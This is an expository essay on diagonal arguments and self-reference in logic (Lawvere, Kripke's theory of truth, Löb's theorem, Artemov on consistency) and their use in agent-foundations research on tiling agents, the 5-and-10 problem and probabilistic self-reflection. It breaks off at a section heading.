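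The scheme works less well for Richard's paradox. The paradox starts with a list of all the English phrases that describe a number between 0 and 1, with the digits of each number written in a row. Replacing each diagonal digit i with 9 − i gives a number that is not on the list, since no digit equals 9 minus itself. But the procedure itself seems to be an English description of that number. Yanofsky admits that the paradox remains and does not know why. One plausible explanation is that the table is not well defined. Every entry must have a definite value before the argument starts, and it is unclear whether a phrase about the whole list describes a number if it is also on the list. Higuchi makes a similar point about adjectives that describe themselves.

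### What the scheme leaves to prove

Each application has to supply its own table and show that the table has the required row. In logic, much of this work consists of naming expressions and making it possible to refer to them. Kauffman (2011), in *Categorical Pairs and the Indicative Shift*, formalises this part separately, using an example by the logician Raymond Smullyan that needs no arithmetic.

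Smullyan's machine prints strings of symbols, including ~, P and R. For any string X, PX means that the machine can print X, and RX means that it can print XX. Putting ~ in front of either negates it. So ~R~R means that the machine cannot print ~R followed by ~R, which is ~R~R itself. Suppose every meaningful string the machine prints is true. If the machine printed ~R~R, that string would be false, so the machine never prints it and the string is true. The symbol R provides the duplication that Gödel had to build out of arithmetic.

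Treating equivalent expressions as the same item causes another problem. Yanofsky does this in his proof of the diagonal lemma, where the table has one row and one column for each class of provably equivalent formulas. Higuchi notes that this requires care because equivalent formulas have different codes. If the row's formula is "z = n", where n is the code of one formula in a class, the entry is true for that formula and false for the others in the class. The solution is to use the formulas themselves as rows and columns, and provable equivalence only to compare the final sentences.

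Yanofsky's proof of Kleene's theorem has the same difficulty. It treats f as an operation on the functions that programs compute, but f operates on program texts and can turn two programs that compute the same function into programs that behave differently. Kleene's theorem still holds, because the usual proof works with texts throughout.

Kleene's theorem also has to handle missing entries, because a row's program may never return the text of another program. The usual proof fills the gap with the program q(x), which can be written out without running x. That step comes from the theory of computation. Higuchi warns that putting a universal machine into a theorem about functions defined on every input would remove the hypothesis that matters.

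Lawvere derived incompleteness from Tarski's theorem. He assumed that a theory T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A. Suppose T is also consistent and complete. If T proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝). If T does not prove A, it does not prove Prov(⌜A⌝) either, so by completeness it refutes both. In each case T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) ↔ A. Prov would therefore be a truth predicate for T, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

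Lawvere's assumption is stronger than it looks, since it fails for some consistent theories. The theory T′ is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that 0 = 1 has a proof without proving 0 = 1. Lawvere's argument therefore does not apply to T′ with its usual provability predicate, although Rosser's theorem shows that T′ is incomplete.

The second incompleteness theorem does not follow from the scheme alone. Higuchi says that renaming the operation g is not enough to obtain it, and Lawvere thought it might require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. The second theorem holds for Prov but not for Rosser's predicate, and this difference comes from Löb's conditions, since the diagonal step works equally well for both predicates.

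Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, isolate a step that assumes very little. Consider a judge that may accept a claim, reject it or leave it undecided, but is never wrong. Suppose some claim is true exactly when the judge does not accept it. The judge cannot accept it, because it would then be false. So the claim is true, and the judge cannot reject it either. The only difficulty is finding such a claim, which the diagonal lemma provides in arithmetic.

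Luo and Xu also apply this to logical puzzles in which the judge sees only some of the conditions. Suppose the visible conditions are "x or y", "x or not y" and "y or not x". Together, these require both x and y to be true. If the hidden condition is "x or y", the puzzle has a solution, but if it is "not x or not y", it has none. No method can distinguish these cases from the visible conditions alone. The diagonal description adds little here, because the judge only lacks information and could settle the question by reading the hidden condition. By contrast, no reasoning from the axioms of Gödel's theory will settle G, even with all of them available.

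### Tables with a row for every permitted function

A system can avoid the obstruction in several ways. It can permit fewer functions, so that it needs fewer rows and may no longer have the troublesome operation g. It can allow undefined values, as a universal machine does, since a blank is a fixed point of the flip. Or it can use values on which every permitted operation has a fixed point. The numbers from 0 to 1 are an example if the system permits only continuous operations, which is why people have looked for a space that represents all its continuous functions into that interval.

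Higuchi gives an example in which the table is full. Its items are all sets of whole numbers, finite or infinite, and each set can serve both as data and as a program. A function from sets to sets is permitted if adding numbers to the input never removes a number from the output, and each number in the output depends on only finitely many numbers in the input. Mathematicians call such functions Scott-continuous, after the logician Dana Scott.

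A permitted function amounts to a collection of instructions of the form "once the input contains every number in the finite set u, output n". To turn an instruction into a number, first let c be the sum of 2ⁱ for all i in u, with c = 0 if u is empty. The code of the instruction is then

(c + n)(c + n + 1)/2 + n.

The instruction "always output 4" has c = 0 and n = 4, so its code is 4 × 5/2 + 4 = 14. The instruction "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2" has c = 2 + 4 = 6 and n = 7, so its code is 13 × 14/2 + 7 = 98. The set {14, 98} is therefore a program with two instructions, and it behaves like this:

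| Input | Output of {14, 98} |
|---|---|
| the empty set | {4} |
| {1} | {4} |
| {1, 2} | {4, 7} |
| {14, 98} | {4} |

In the last line, the program receives itself as input. It outputs only 4, because neither 1 nor 2 is among its own members.

Let E(a, b) be the output of program a on input b. Every permitted function f has a row in this table, the one where a is the set of codes of all instructions that f satisfies. This does not conflict with Cantor's theorem. There are more functions from sets to sets than there are sets, but a set of codes determines each permitted function, so there are only as many permitted functions as sets.

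By Lawvere's theorem, every permitted operation on sets of whole numbers has a fixed point. For example, the operation that adds 1 to every number in a set and then puts in 0 has the set of all whole numbers as its fixed point. The operation that replaces a set with its complement has no fixed point, since no set equals its complement. But it is not permitted, because adding a number to the input removes it from the output.

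A full table of this kind therefore limits what the permitted functions can do. A program in this system can respond to what a set contains, including its own code, but never to the absence of an element. For example, some permitted function outputs 7 if 1 is in the input, but none outputs 7 because 1 is missing.

One can also reach a fixed point in stages. Starting from the empty set, the operation that adds 1 to each member of a set and then puts in 0 gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2} and so on. Together these stages make up the set of all whole numbers, which is a fixed point. The operation that only puts in 0 reaches {0} and stays there. Every set containing 0 is a fixed point of that operation, and the stages lead to the smallest one, {0}. Lawvere's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not pick out the smallest.

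### Kripke's theory of truth

In *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975), the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave a language its own truth predicate by a construction in stages. Tarski had avoided the liar paradox by dividing language into levels, each able to describe truth only for the levels below it. Kripke remarked that sentences in Tarski's hierarchy are safe and have levels that do not depend on empirical facts (quoted in Vollet 2021). Whether an ordinary sentence is paradoxical, however, can depend on such facts. For example, "The sentence on the blackboard is not true" is harmless if the blackboard says that 2 + 2 = 5, but paradoxical if it is itself the only sentence on the blackboard.

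Kripke allowed sentences to have no truth value. Under one common set of rules for such gaps, "not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and has no value if A has none. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value. Filling a gap in one part can give the whole sentence a value, but never changes a value the sentence already has.

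The construction starts with the language of arithmetic and a new predicate Tr:

1. At first, Tr has no value for any sentence. Sentences without Tr have their ordinary values, so "2 + 2 = 4" is true.
2. At the next stage, Tr holds of every sentence that was true at the previous stage and fails for every sentence that was false. "Tr(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝)" is now true.
3. Repeat this step. The sentence stating that "Tr(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝)" is true now becomes true as well.
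4. After all the finite stages, combine everything they have settled and continue through the infinite ordinals.

The infinite stages matter because a general claim can depend on infinitely many sentences. One example is the claim that all sentences made by putting Tr in front of "0 = 0" any number of times are true. This claim gets a value only after all the finite stages.

Later stages only add values, and the language has no more sentences than there are whole numbers, so the process eventually reaches a stage where nothing changes. At this fixed point, A and Tr(⌜A⌝) are both true, both false or both without a value. Wintein (2011) calls the two sentences intersubstitutable.

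The liar sentence L always has the same value as "not Tr(⌜L⌝)". It could get a value at some stage only if it already had one at an earlier stage, so it never gets one. "No value" is a fixed point of negation, just as the blank is a fixed point of the flip.

This does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the truth schema does not hold for L. Both sides of its equivalence lack a value, and so does the equivalence.

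Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a value in the smallest fixed point. There are many other fixed points, in which more sentences have values (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026, *Notes to Liar Paradox*). "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, but one can start the construction by counting it as either true or false and reach a fixed point either way. The liar has no value in any fixed point, and Kripke called such sentences paradoxical.

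The standard objection is that what the theory implies about the liar cannot be truly stated in the theory's own language. L has no truth value, so it is not true. But in that language, "L is not true" is the sentence "not Tr(⌜L⌝)", which has no truth value either. Someone who explains the theory therefore asserts something that is not true under the theory.

Adding a stronger kind of denial to the language does not solve the problem. Suppose the strong denial of a sentence is true when the sentence is false or has no value, and false when the sentence is true. This operation has no fixed point among the three values, and Yanofsky fits the resulting paradox, which he calls the strong liar, into his scheme. Kripke's construction excludes the operation because it does not preserve earlier results. If a sentence has no value, its strong denial is true, but if the sentence later becomes true,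 the denial has to become false. The powerset model excludes complements for the same reason.

One reply is to say in a richer language that a sentence lacks a truth value. Kripke's definitions of "grounded" and "paradoxical" already belong to the set theory in which he describes the construction. Using a richer language keeps the theory consistent, but it brings back Tarski's separation between a language and the language used to describe it, at least for such claims.

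Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar*, replies that the same words can have a second reading. He starts from a larger fixed point than the smallest one and, once the construction is complete, treats every sentence that it did not make true as not true. On this reading, "L is not true" is true because the first evaluation gave L no value. The verdict can be stated without a new symbol, but A and Tr(⌜A⌝) can then differ in truth value. On the second reading, L is true, while Tr(⌜L⌝) is false because Tr still records the results of the first evaluation.

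## From 2010: Löb's theorem and agents that trust their own proofs

In Kripke's theory of truth, "This sentence is true" can start out as either true or false. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether a similar sentence, one that asserts its own provability, has a proof (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). By the diagonal lemma, a theory T has such a sentence H, which is provably equivalent to Prov(⌜H⌝), the statement that H has a proof in T. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, has no proof in T if T is consistent.

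Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that a sentence asserting its own provability in formal arithmetic is provable there. His first version answered only this question of Henkin's, and the journal's referee suggested the general theorem, which says that if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The theorem became a practical difficulty after 2010, when Vladimir Slepnev described on the online forum LessWrong a program that chooses actions by searching for proofs of their consequences.

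### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that meets the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence S, if T proves Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, then T proves S.

If everything T proves is true, then every implication of the form Prov(⌜S⌝) → S is also true. One might expect T to prove them all, but by Löb's theorem it proves them only for the sentences it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to both its own provability and S:

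1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which T proves D ↔ (Prov(⌜D⌝) → S).
2. Now reason in T, and suppose that D has a proof. Together with the equivalence in step 1, it gives a proof of Prov(⌜D⌝) → S.
3. If D has a proof, then Prov(⌜D⌝) has one too. Combined with the proof from step 2, it gives a proof of S. So T proves Prov(⌜D⌝) → Prov(⌜S⌝).
4. By assumption, T proves Prov(⌜S⌝) → S. So T proves Prov(⌜D⌝) → S.
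5. By step 1, the sentence just proved is equivalent to D. So T proves D.
6. T can check this proof, so it proves Prov(⌜D⌝). By step 4, it then proves S.

Henkin's sentence H meets the assumption because T proves Prov(⌜H⌝) ↔ H, so T proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves Con(T), which states that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. Then T proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof in T, then 0 = 1", because an implication with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

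Löb noticed that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. This seems to prove every sentence, and unlike the liar paradox, it doesn't need the word "not". The formal proof avoids the paradox because Prov(⌜S⌝) → S is not automatically provable in T.

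Löb's theorem can also help programs that act on proofs to cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's text, and each must cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Let each program cooperate if it finds a proof in T that the other will. If T proves that both cooperate, then each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate, and they do. This argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and speed, and obtained cooperation there too.

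### An agent that must approve its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied agents that replace themselves with improved versions. They wanted an agent to approve a successor that reasons in the same way, which could then approve its own successor, and so on. They called this "tiling", after a pattern that repeats across a floor.

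Their agent has a goal G and a theory T. It takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of a → G, the statement that taking a achieves the goal. Now suppose that one available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory:

1. Before building the successor, the agent must prove that whatever action b the successor takes will achieve G.
2. It knows the successor's rule. So it can prove that if the successor takes b, then T proves b → G.
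3. It now has to get from "T proves b → G" to b → G itself. It needs the implication Prov(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor only if it has already checked every action the successor might take. But a better reasoner is worth building because it may find good actions its builder hasn't thought of. The agent may be unable to approve the successor even when it knows the successor's entire program. The LessWrong entry *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

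An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ together with every implication "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ contains the implications needed in step 3. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can approve no further successor of this kind.

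Starting with a stronger theory doesn't help much. An agent that used all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on at once could trust each of them, but not the whole collection. Its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, and the chain from there would be finite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented an endless sequence of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust the next, but each successor still uses a weaker theory than the agent that built it.

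Another repair in their paper, due to Benja Fallenstein, lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and, for every formula A(x), the axiom that if this theory proves A(κ) and κ is greater than 0, then A(κ − 1). These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are true because the condition that κ is greater than 0 fails. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n, so the axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

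Suppose an agent acts only on a proof that the next κ steps will be safe, and that building a successor takes one safe step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor acts only on a proof that it will be safe for κ steps, and by the axiom the agent may conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step gives κ safe steps, so the agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule.

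We can see from outside the theory that this reasoning holds for every value of κ, so nothing ever goes wrong, but the agent never proves that. It can't generally infer a sentence without κ from the fact that its theory proves it, because the theory doesn't prove that κ is greater than 0. Adding that as an axiom would produce a theory that could always make this inference about its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem that theory would be inconsistent.

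*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post from 2025, changes what the agent has to prove. In its toy problem, a program X is asked whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. Every program in every chain of successors should take the chocolate, and a program is called good if this holds for all chains that start with it. X takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. T then cannot prove that X is good, unless T is inconsistent. If it could, it would also prove, for any Y, that if T proves Y is good, then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that a Y that refuses chocolate is good, although T can also prove that this Y is not good.

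The post instead defines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. Let X accept exactly the programs that T proves good. To prove X good, T then has to prove only that if X accepts Y, T proves Y good. This follows from X's rule, so X accepts itself. Anyone who trusts T can conclude that every program in the chain will take the chocolate, but T cannot prove this. X also rejects a program that accepts Y after finding only a proof that Y can be proved good, because approving that program would require T to prove that its own theorems about what it can prove are true.

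### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that compares its options by proof has a further problem, because it has to prove things about actions it won't take. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes Slepnev's agent, which looks for a proof of what U will be for each value of A, then takes the action with the best result. It is meant to prove "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 10, then U = 10".

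In logic, however, an implication with a false first part is true. If the agent takes 5, then "if A = 10, then U = 0" and "if A = 10, then U = 1,000,000" are both true. An agent that finds a proof of the U = 0 statement first may take the five-dollar bill, which makes that statement true.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from 2012, showed that this can happen even when the theory proves only truths. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a family of proposals for how agents should choose.) His agent receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and, if it shows some action to be best, takes that action. Suppose the proofs come from a search program Q that looks only for a proof of this sentence S:

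If A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then Q finds it, and the agent checks it and takes 5.
2. The agent now has five dollars, so the first half of S is true. It did not take 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves Prov(⌜S⌝) → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S. So Q does find a proof, and the agent takes the five-dollar bill.

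In *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*, the agent loses five dollars even though it checks every step. Commenters pointed out that the proof searcher, Q, differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that without a hostile search program, step 1 depends on the order of the search. If the agent first finds a proof that favours the ten-dollar bill, it stops searching, so S may be provable without being true. To prove Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, T would have to show that no such proof comes earlier. The objection is sound. The original argument shows only that checking a proof's validity isn't enough to protect an agent that searches for proofs, not that every such agent takes the smaller bill.

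Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids the problem because it needs a proof about only one action, the one it takes. As Fallenstein notes, the same holds for an agent that only needs U to reach some fixed minimum, such as 7. But the problem returns for an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove that another is better. If the default is to take the ten-dollar bill, a proof of S would lead the agent to take the five instead.

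### Acting against proofs of one's own action

Slepnev's remedy was to have the agent look for a proof that it will not take a certain action before it compares its options. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. Fallenstein's note calls this "playing chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves first.

Suppose T had a proof, within the range of the agent's search, that A is not 10. The agent would find the proof and take 10. T can prove what a finite run of the agent's program outputs, so it would also prove that A is 10, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists. The agent thus keeps its own theory from proving in advance which options it will reject, much as the contrary agent in the 1950s arguments about determinism defeated other people's predictions.

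This also removes the misleading proof in the example. T can prove from a description of the situation that A = 10 implies U = 10. If T also proved that A = 10 implies U = 0, it would prove that A is not 10, and the agent would then take the ten-dollar bill.

A real program can only search proofs up to some length. T can always prove which action such an agent rejects, since a proof can follow the agent's whole run. But that proof must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and acted against it. The rule therefore works only if any misleading proof is short enough to yield a proof about the agent's own action within the limit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares the rule to random exploration, in which an agent that works with probabilities occasionally tries each action to gather evidence about all of them.

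### Theories that prove their own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and some weaker theories can prove their own consistency. The American computer scientist Dan Willard began publishing such theories in 1993. His theories can express that z is the product of x and y, and can prove it for particular numbers, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

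Multiplication matters because formulas and proofs are encoded as numbers. Joining two texts adds their lengths, so the code of the result is about as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that can't prove that products always exist therefore can't prove in general that one can join two proofs or substitute a long expression into a formula. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem requires the theory to prove such facts about its own formulas.

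Each of Willard's theories has an axiom stating that the theory's axioms, including this one, are consistent. The diagonal method makes it possible to write an axiom that refers to itself in this way. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent, but Willard proved, using ordinary arithmetic, that his theories stay consistent. The proof of consistency within such a theory is a single line citing the axiom, so the reason to believe the theory is consistent comes from Willard's proof in a stronger theory.

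If the theory can prove that any two numbers have a sum, the axiom must also be limited to proofs that don't use lemmas in the ordinary way. Willard's *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) cites his 2005 article on the "partial respects" in which such a system can verify its own consistency. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) reaches the same type of result by a different method.

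An agent that has to approve its successor would need to know more than that the successor's theory is consistent. The theory T′ is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, so consistency does not guarantee that a theory's conclusions are true.

### Artemov: consistency one proof at a time

Artemov (2026) claims in *Provability of Consistency* that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the sentence Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert was concerned with actual proofs, which are coded by ordinary numbers, whereas Con(PA) also covers the extra elements that follow the ordinary numbers in some models of PA.

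Artemov therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of sentences, one for each number n, stating that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. His proof of the series, which he calls a selector proof, consists of a program s that takes any n and returns a proof in PA of the sentence for n, and a single proof in PA that s always succeeds.

Given the code of a proof, s first computes how complex the formulas in it are. Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, so s uses a definition that covers them all. It then shows, line by line, that the axioms are true in this sense and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line.

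Gödel's theorem still applies to Con(PA). PA proves that each sentence in the series has a proof, but to conclude that they are all true, it would also have to prove that the sentences it proves are true. Artemov cites Elijah Gadsby's result that if a single finite set of PA's axioms were enough for all the proofs that s returns, PA could prove Con(PA). So the proofs must use more and more axioms as the formulas become more complex.

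Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that PA can prove the series equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, but cannot do the same for Con(PA). Con(PA) is indeed stronger, because adding it to PA yields new theorems, while adding the whole series yields none, since PA already proves each sentence in it. This doesn't settle whether the series is what "PA is consistent" means, and the fact that the series adds nothing to PA could equally be a reason to reject that reading.

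One objection is that a program like s is too easy to find. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a much simpler one. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the program turns that check into a proof that it does not. If n does, the program extends the coded proof to a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, because everything follows from a contradiction. The theory can prove that this program always succeeds, and the same method works for an inconsistent theory.

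Artemov discusses the same kind of program and rejects it because it doesn't correspond to a genuine argument for consistency. He requires an informal mathematical proof first, then uses the formal version to check that the proof makes no assumptions from outside PA. This depends on a judgement that no formal test can replace, but he replies that defenders of the usual view also need one to dismiss the consistency statement built from Rosser's predicate.

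Grobner formalizes the stricter requirement by requiring the selector to take the finitely many axioms that a given proof uses and show that no contradiction follows from them. He proves that standard set theory and every extension of PA whose axioms a program can list have such a selector. But if we start from PA, T′ is one of these extensions, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it also proves that it is inconsistent. The formal part alone therefore gives little reason to trust a theory, and the reason to believe its axioms are true has to come from the informal argument.

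Artemov also reports that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA) as an added axiom.

He also says that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but it doesn't remove the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found. Their agent has to infer b → G from "T proves b → G" before it knows which b its successor will choose. Grobner notes that selector proofs give no general way to infer truth from provability. Similarly, in the 2025 chocolate example, T proves that a proof will exist in each case, but only someone who trusts T can infer that the conclusions are true.

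### Agents that do not need proof

The Löbian obstacle concerns agents whose decisions require proof. A company that replaces one program with another usually relies on tests and experience, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the replacement. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results about such approval for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, provides another form of self-trust.

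Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its initial beliefs to judge its whole plan for every situation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed follow-up, states the main theorem, that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to taking its best ordinary action. The reasoning is roughly that changing itself so as to take some action later is worth no more than taking that action later. If the agent also expects its later self to choose well, it gains nothing by modifying itself.

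The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is true of no real agent. The follow-up replaces this assumption with estimates that improve through experience, and claims that the agent's average preference for modifying itself then tends to zero. One version needs an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are connected. Another requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. The agent does not have to try irreversible changes to itself, but it could still occasionally make a bad one, because only the average tends to zero.

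Demski writes in *Coherent Care* that he has many ideas for improving on his tiling results but has found it hard to narrow them down to an achievable next step. A commenter on his *Seeking Collaborators* suggests avoiding some of the difficulty by keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting the system improve only what is below it. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for the fixed level, but it also could not improve that level.

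## From 2013: self-reference with probabilities

The contrary agent defeats every forecast of "left" or "right", because the function that swaps two options has no fixed point. A probability forecast is harder to defeat. Replacing p with 1 − p leaves 1/2 unchanged, and every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and ends on or below it, so it meets the line somewhere. Since 2013, researchers have used this fact and its generalisations to build systems that assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. Statisticians had already found in the 1980s what happens when the reaction to a forecast is discontinuous.

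### Forecasts that the weather contradicts

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 40% of those with a forecast of 40%, and so on. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, and Philip Dawid published a very simple example in reply. If it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no day with a forecast of 50% or more, no deterministic method can be calibrated.

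Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that forecasters can stay calibrated by choosing their forecasts partly at random. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and on all earlier forecasts, but not on the result of that day's random choice. A simpler method, which Foster published a year later, works roughly as follows for forecasts in whole percentages:

1. For each percentage, keep a record of how often it has rained on the days with that forecast.
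2. If some percentage has an accurate record, or no record yet, announce it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring percentages, such as 49% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair exists because it can't have rained too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%.
4. Toss a weighted coin to decide which of the two to announce.

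Rain makes the records worse if the forecaster announced the lower percentage and better if they announced the higher one. A dry day has the opposite effect. The forecaster can weight the coin so that these effects roughly cancel on average, whether or not it rains.

The two forecasts are only one percentage point apart, but choosing between them at random defeats Dawid's example, which depends on knowing which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. Random choice would not help if the weather could react to the forecast actually announced. Calibration is also a weak standard, since a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated if rainy and dry days alternate.

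### A probability for the liar sentence

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a language that can refer to the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The theorem still holds, because the language has a probability symbol but no truth predicate.

Let Pr(A) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence A, and let P(⌜A⌝) be the expression in the language meant to denote that probability. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that every theorem of some background theory T gets probability 1 and Pr(A) always equals Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B).

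The system cannot always know its own probabilities exactly. Suppose that whenever Pr(A) = p, it were certain that P(⌜A⌝) = p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N that is provably equivalent to "P(⌜N⌝) < 1". If Pr(N) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of N, which would make Pr(N) equal to 1. If Pr(N) were 1, the system would be certain that P(⌜N⌝) = 1, and so certain that N is false, which would make Pr(N) equal to 0.

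Christiano and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

The system thus knows each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but it need not know the exact value. Now take a liar sentence D that is provably equivalent to "P(⌜D⌝) < 1/2":

1. If Pr(D) were below 1/2, the system would be certain that P(⌜D⌝) < 1/2. It would then be certain of D, so Pr(D) would be 1.
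2. If Pr(D) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that P(⌜D⌝) > 1/2. It would then be certain that D is false, so Pr(D) would be 0.
3. So Pr(D) = 1/2.

When D has probability exactly 1/2, the principle only makes the system certain that P(⌜D⌝) lies between any two rational numbers on either side of 1/2. It doesn't determine whether P(⌜D⌝) is below 1/2, and the system assigns probability 1/2 to the statement that it is.

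To show that such probabilities exist, Christiano and colleagues used a generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for functions whose values are sets. The proof maps each coherent Pr to the set of all coherent Q that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(⌜A⌝) < b" about Pr. This set is never empty, because one can always interpret the symbol P as Pr. The average of two members is also a member. Finally, if assignments Pr₁, Pr₂, … approach Pr, and members Q₁, Q₂, … of their respective sets approach Q, then Q belongs to the set for Pr. This step needs the strict inequalities. If a < Pr(A) < b, then a < Prₙ(A) < b for all large enough n, whereas the exact value of Prₙ(A) might change at every step. The theorem therefore guarantees a Pr that belongs to its own set, and such a Pr satisfies the reflection principle.

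This loses some exactness, as N shows. By the first half of the earlier argument, Pr(N) = 1, so the system assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P(⌜N⌝) is below 1. It also assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(⌜N⌝) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. No ordinary real number is below 1 and above all of these. Like T′, the theory that proves its own inconsistency, these claims are consistent because they can hold in structures with additional elements. In such structures, a number can be below 1 by less than any ordinary positive fraction.

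The logician Haim Gaifman's condition excludes such beliefs. It requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. Together with the basic facts of arithmetic, the condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument to show that such priors cannot be arithmetically definable.

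Even without Gaifman's condition, no program can calculate the probabilities. If one could, it could also round them to answer "yes" or "no" to every sentence, with "yes" for every theorem of T and "no" for every sentence T refutes. But some sentence is equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to this sentence". If the program answers "no", its run can be verified in T, so T proves the sentence. If it answers "yes", T refutes the sentence in the same way, so the program is wrong in both cases.

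*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead builds on Kripke's theory of truth. Its construction may settle only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1, much as Kripke leaves the liar without a truth value. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests adding to a theory the principle that everything it proves has probability 1. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't contain the principle that everything it proves is true. The new principle is weaker because a sentence can have probability 1 and still be false, as N illustrates.

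### Reflective oracles

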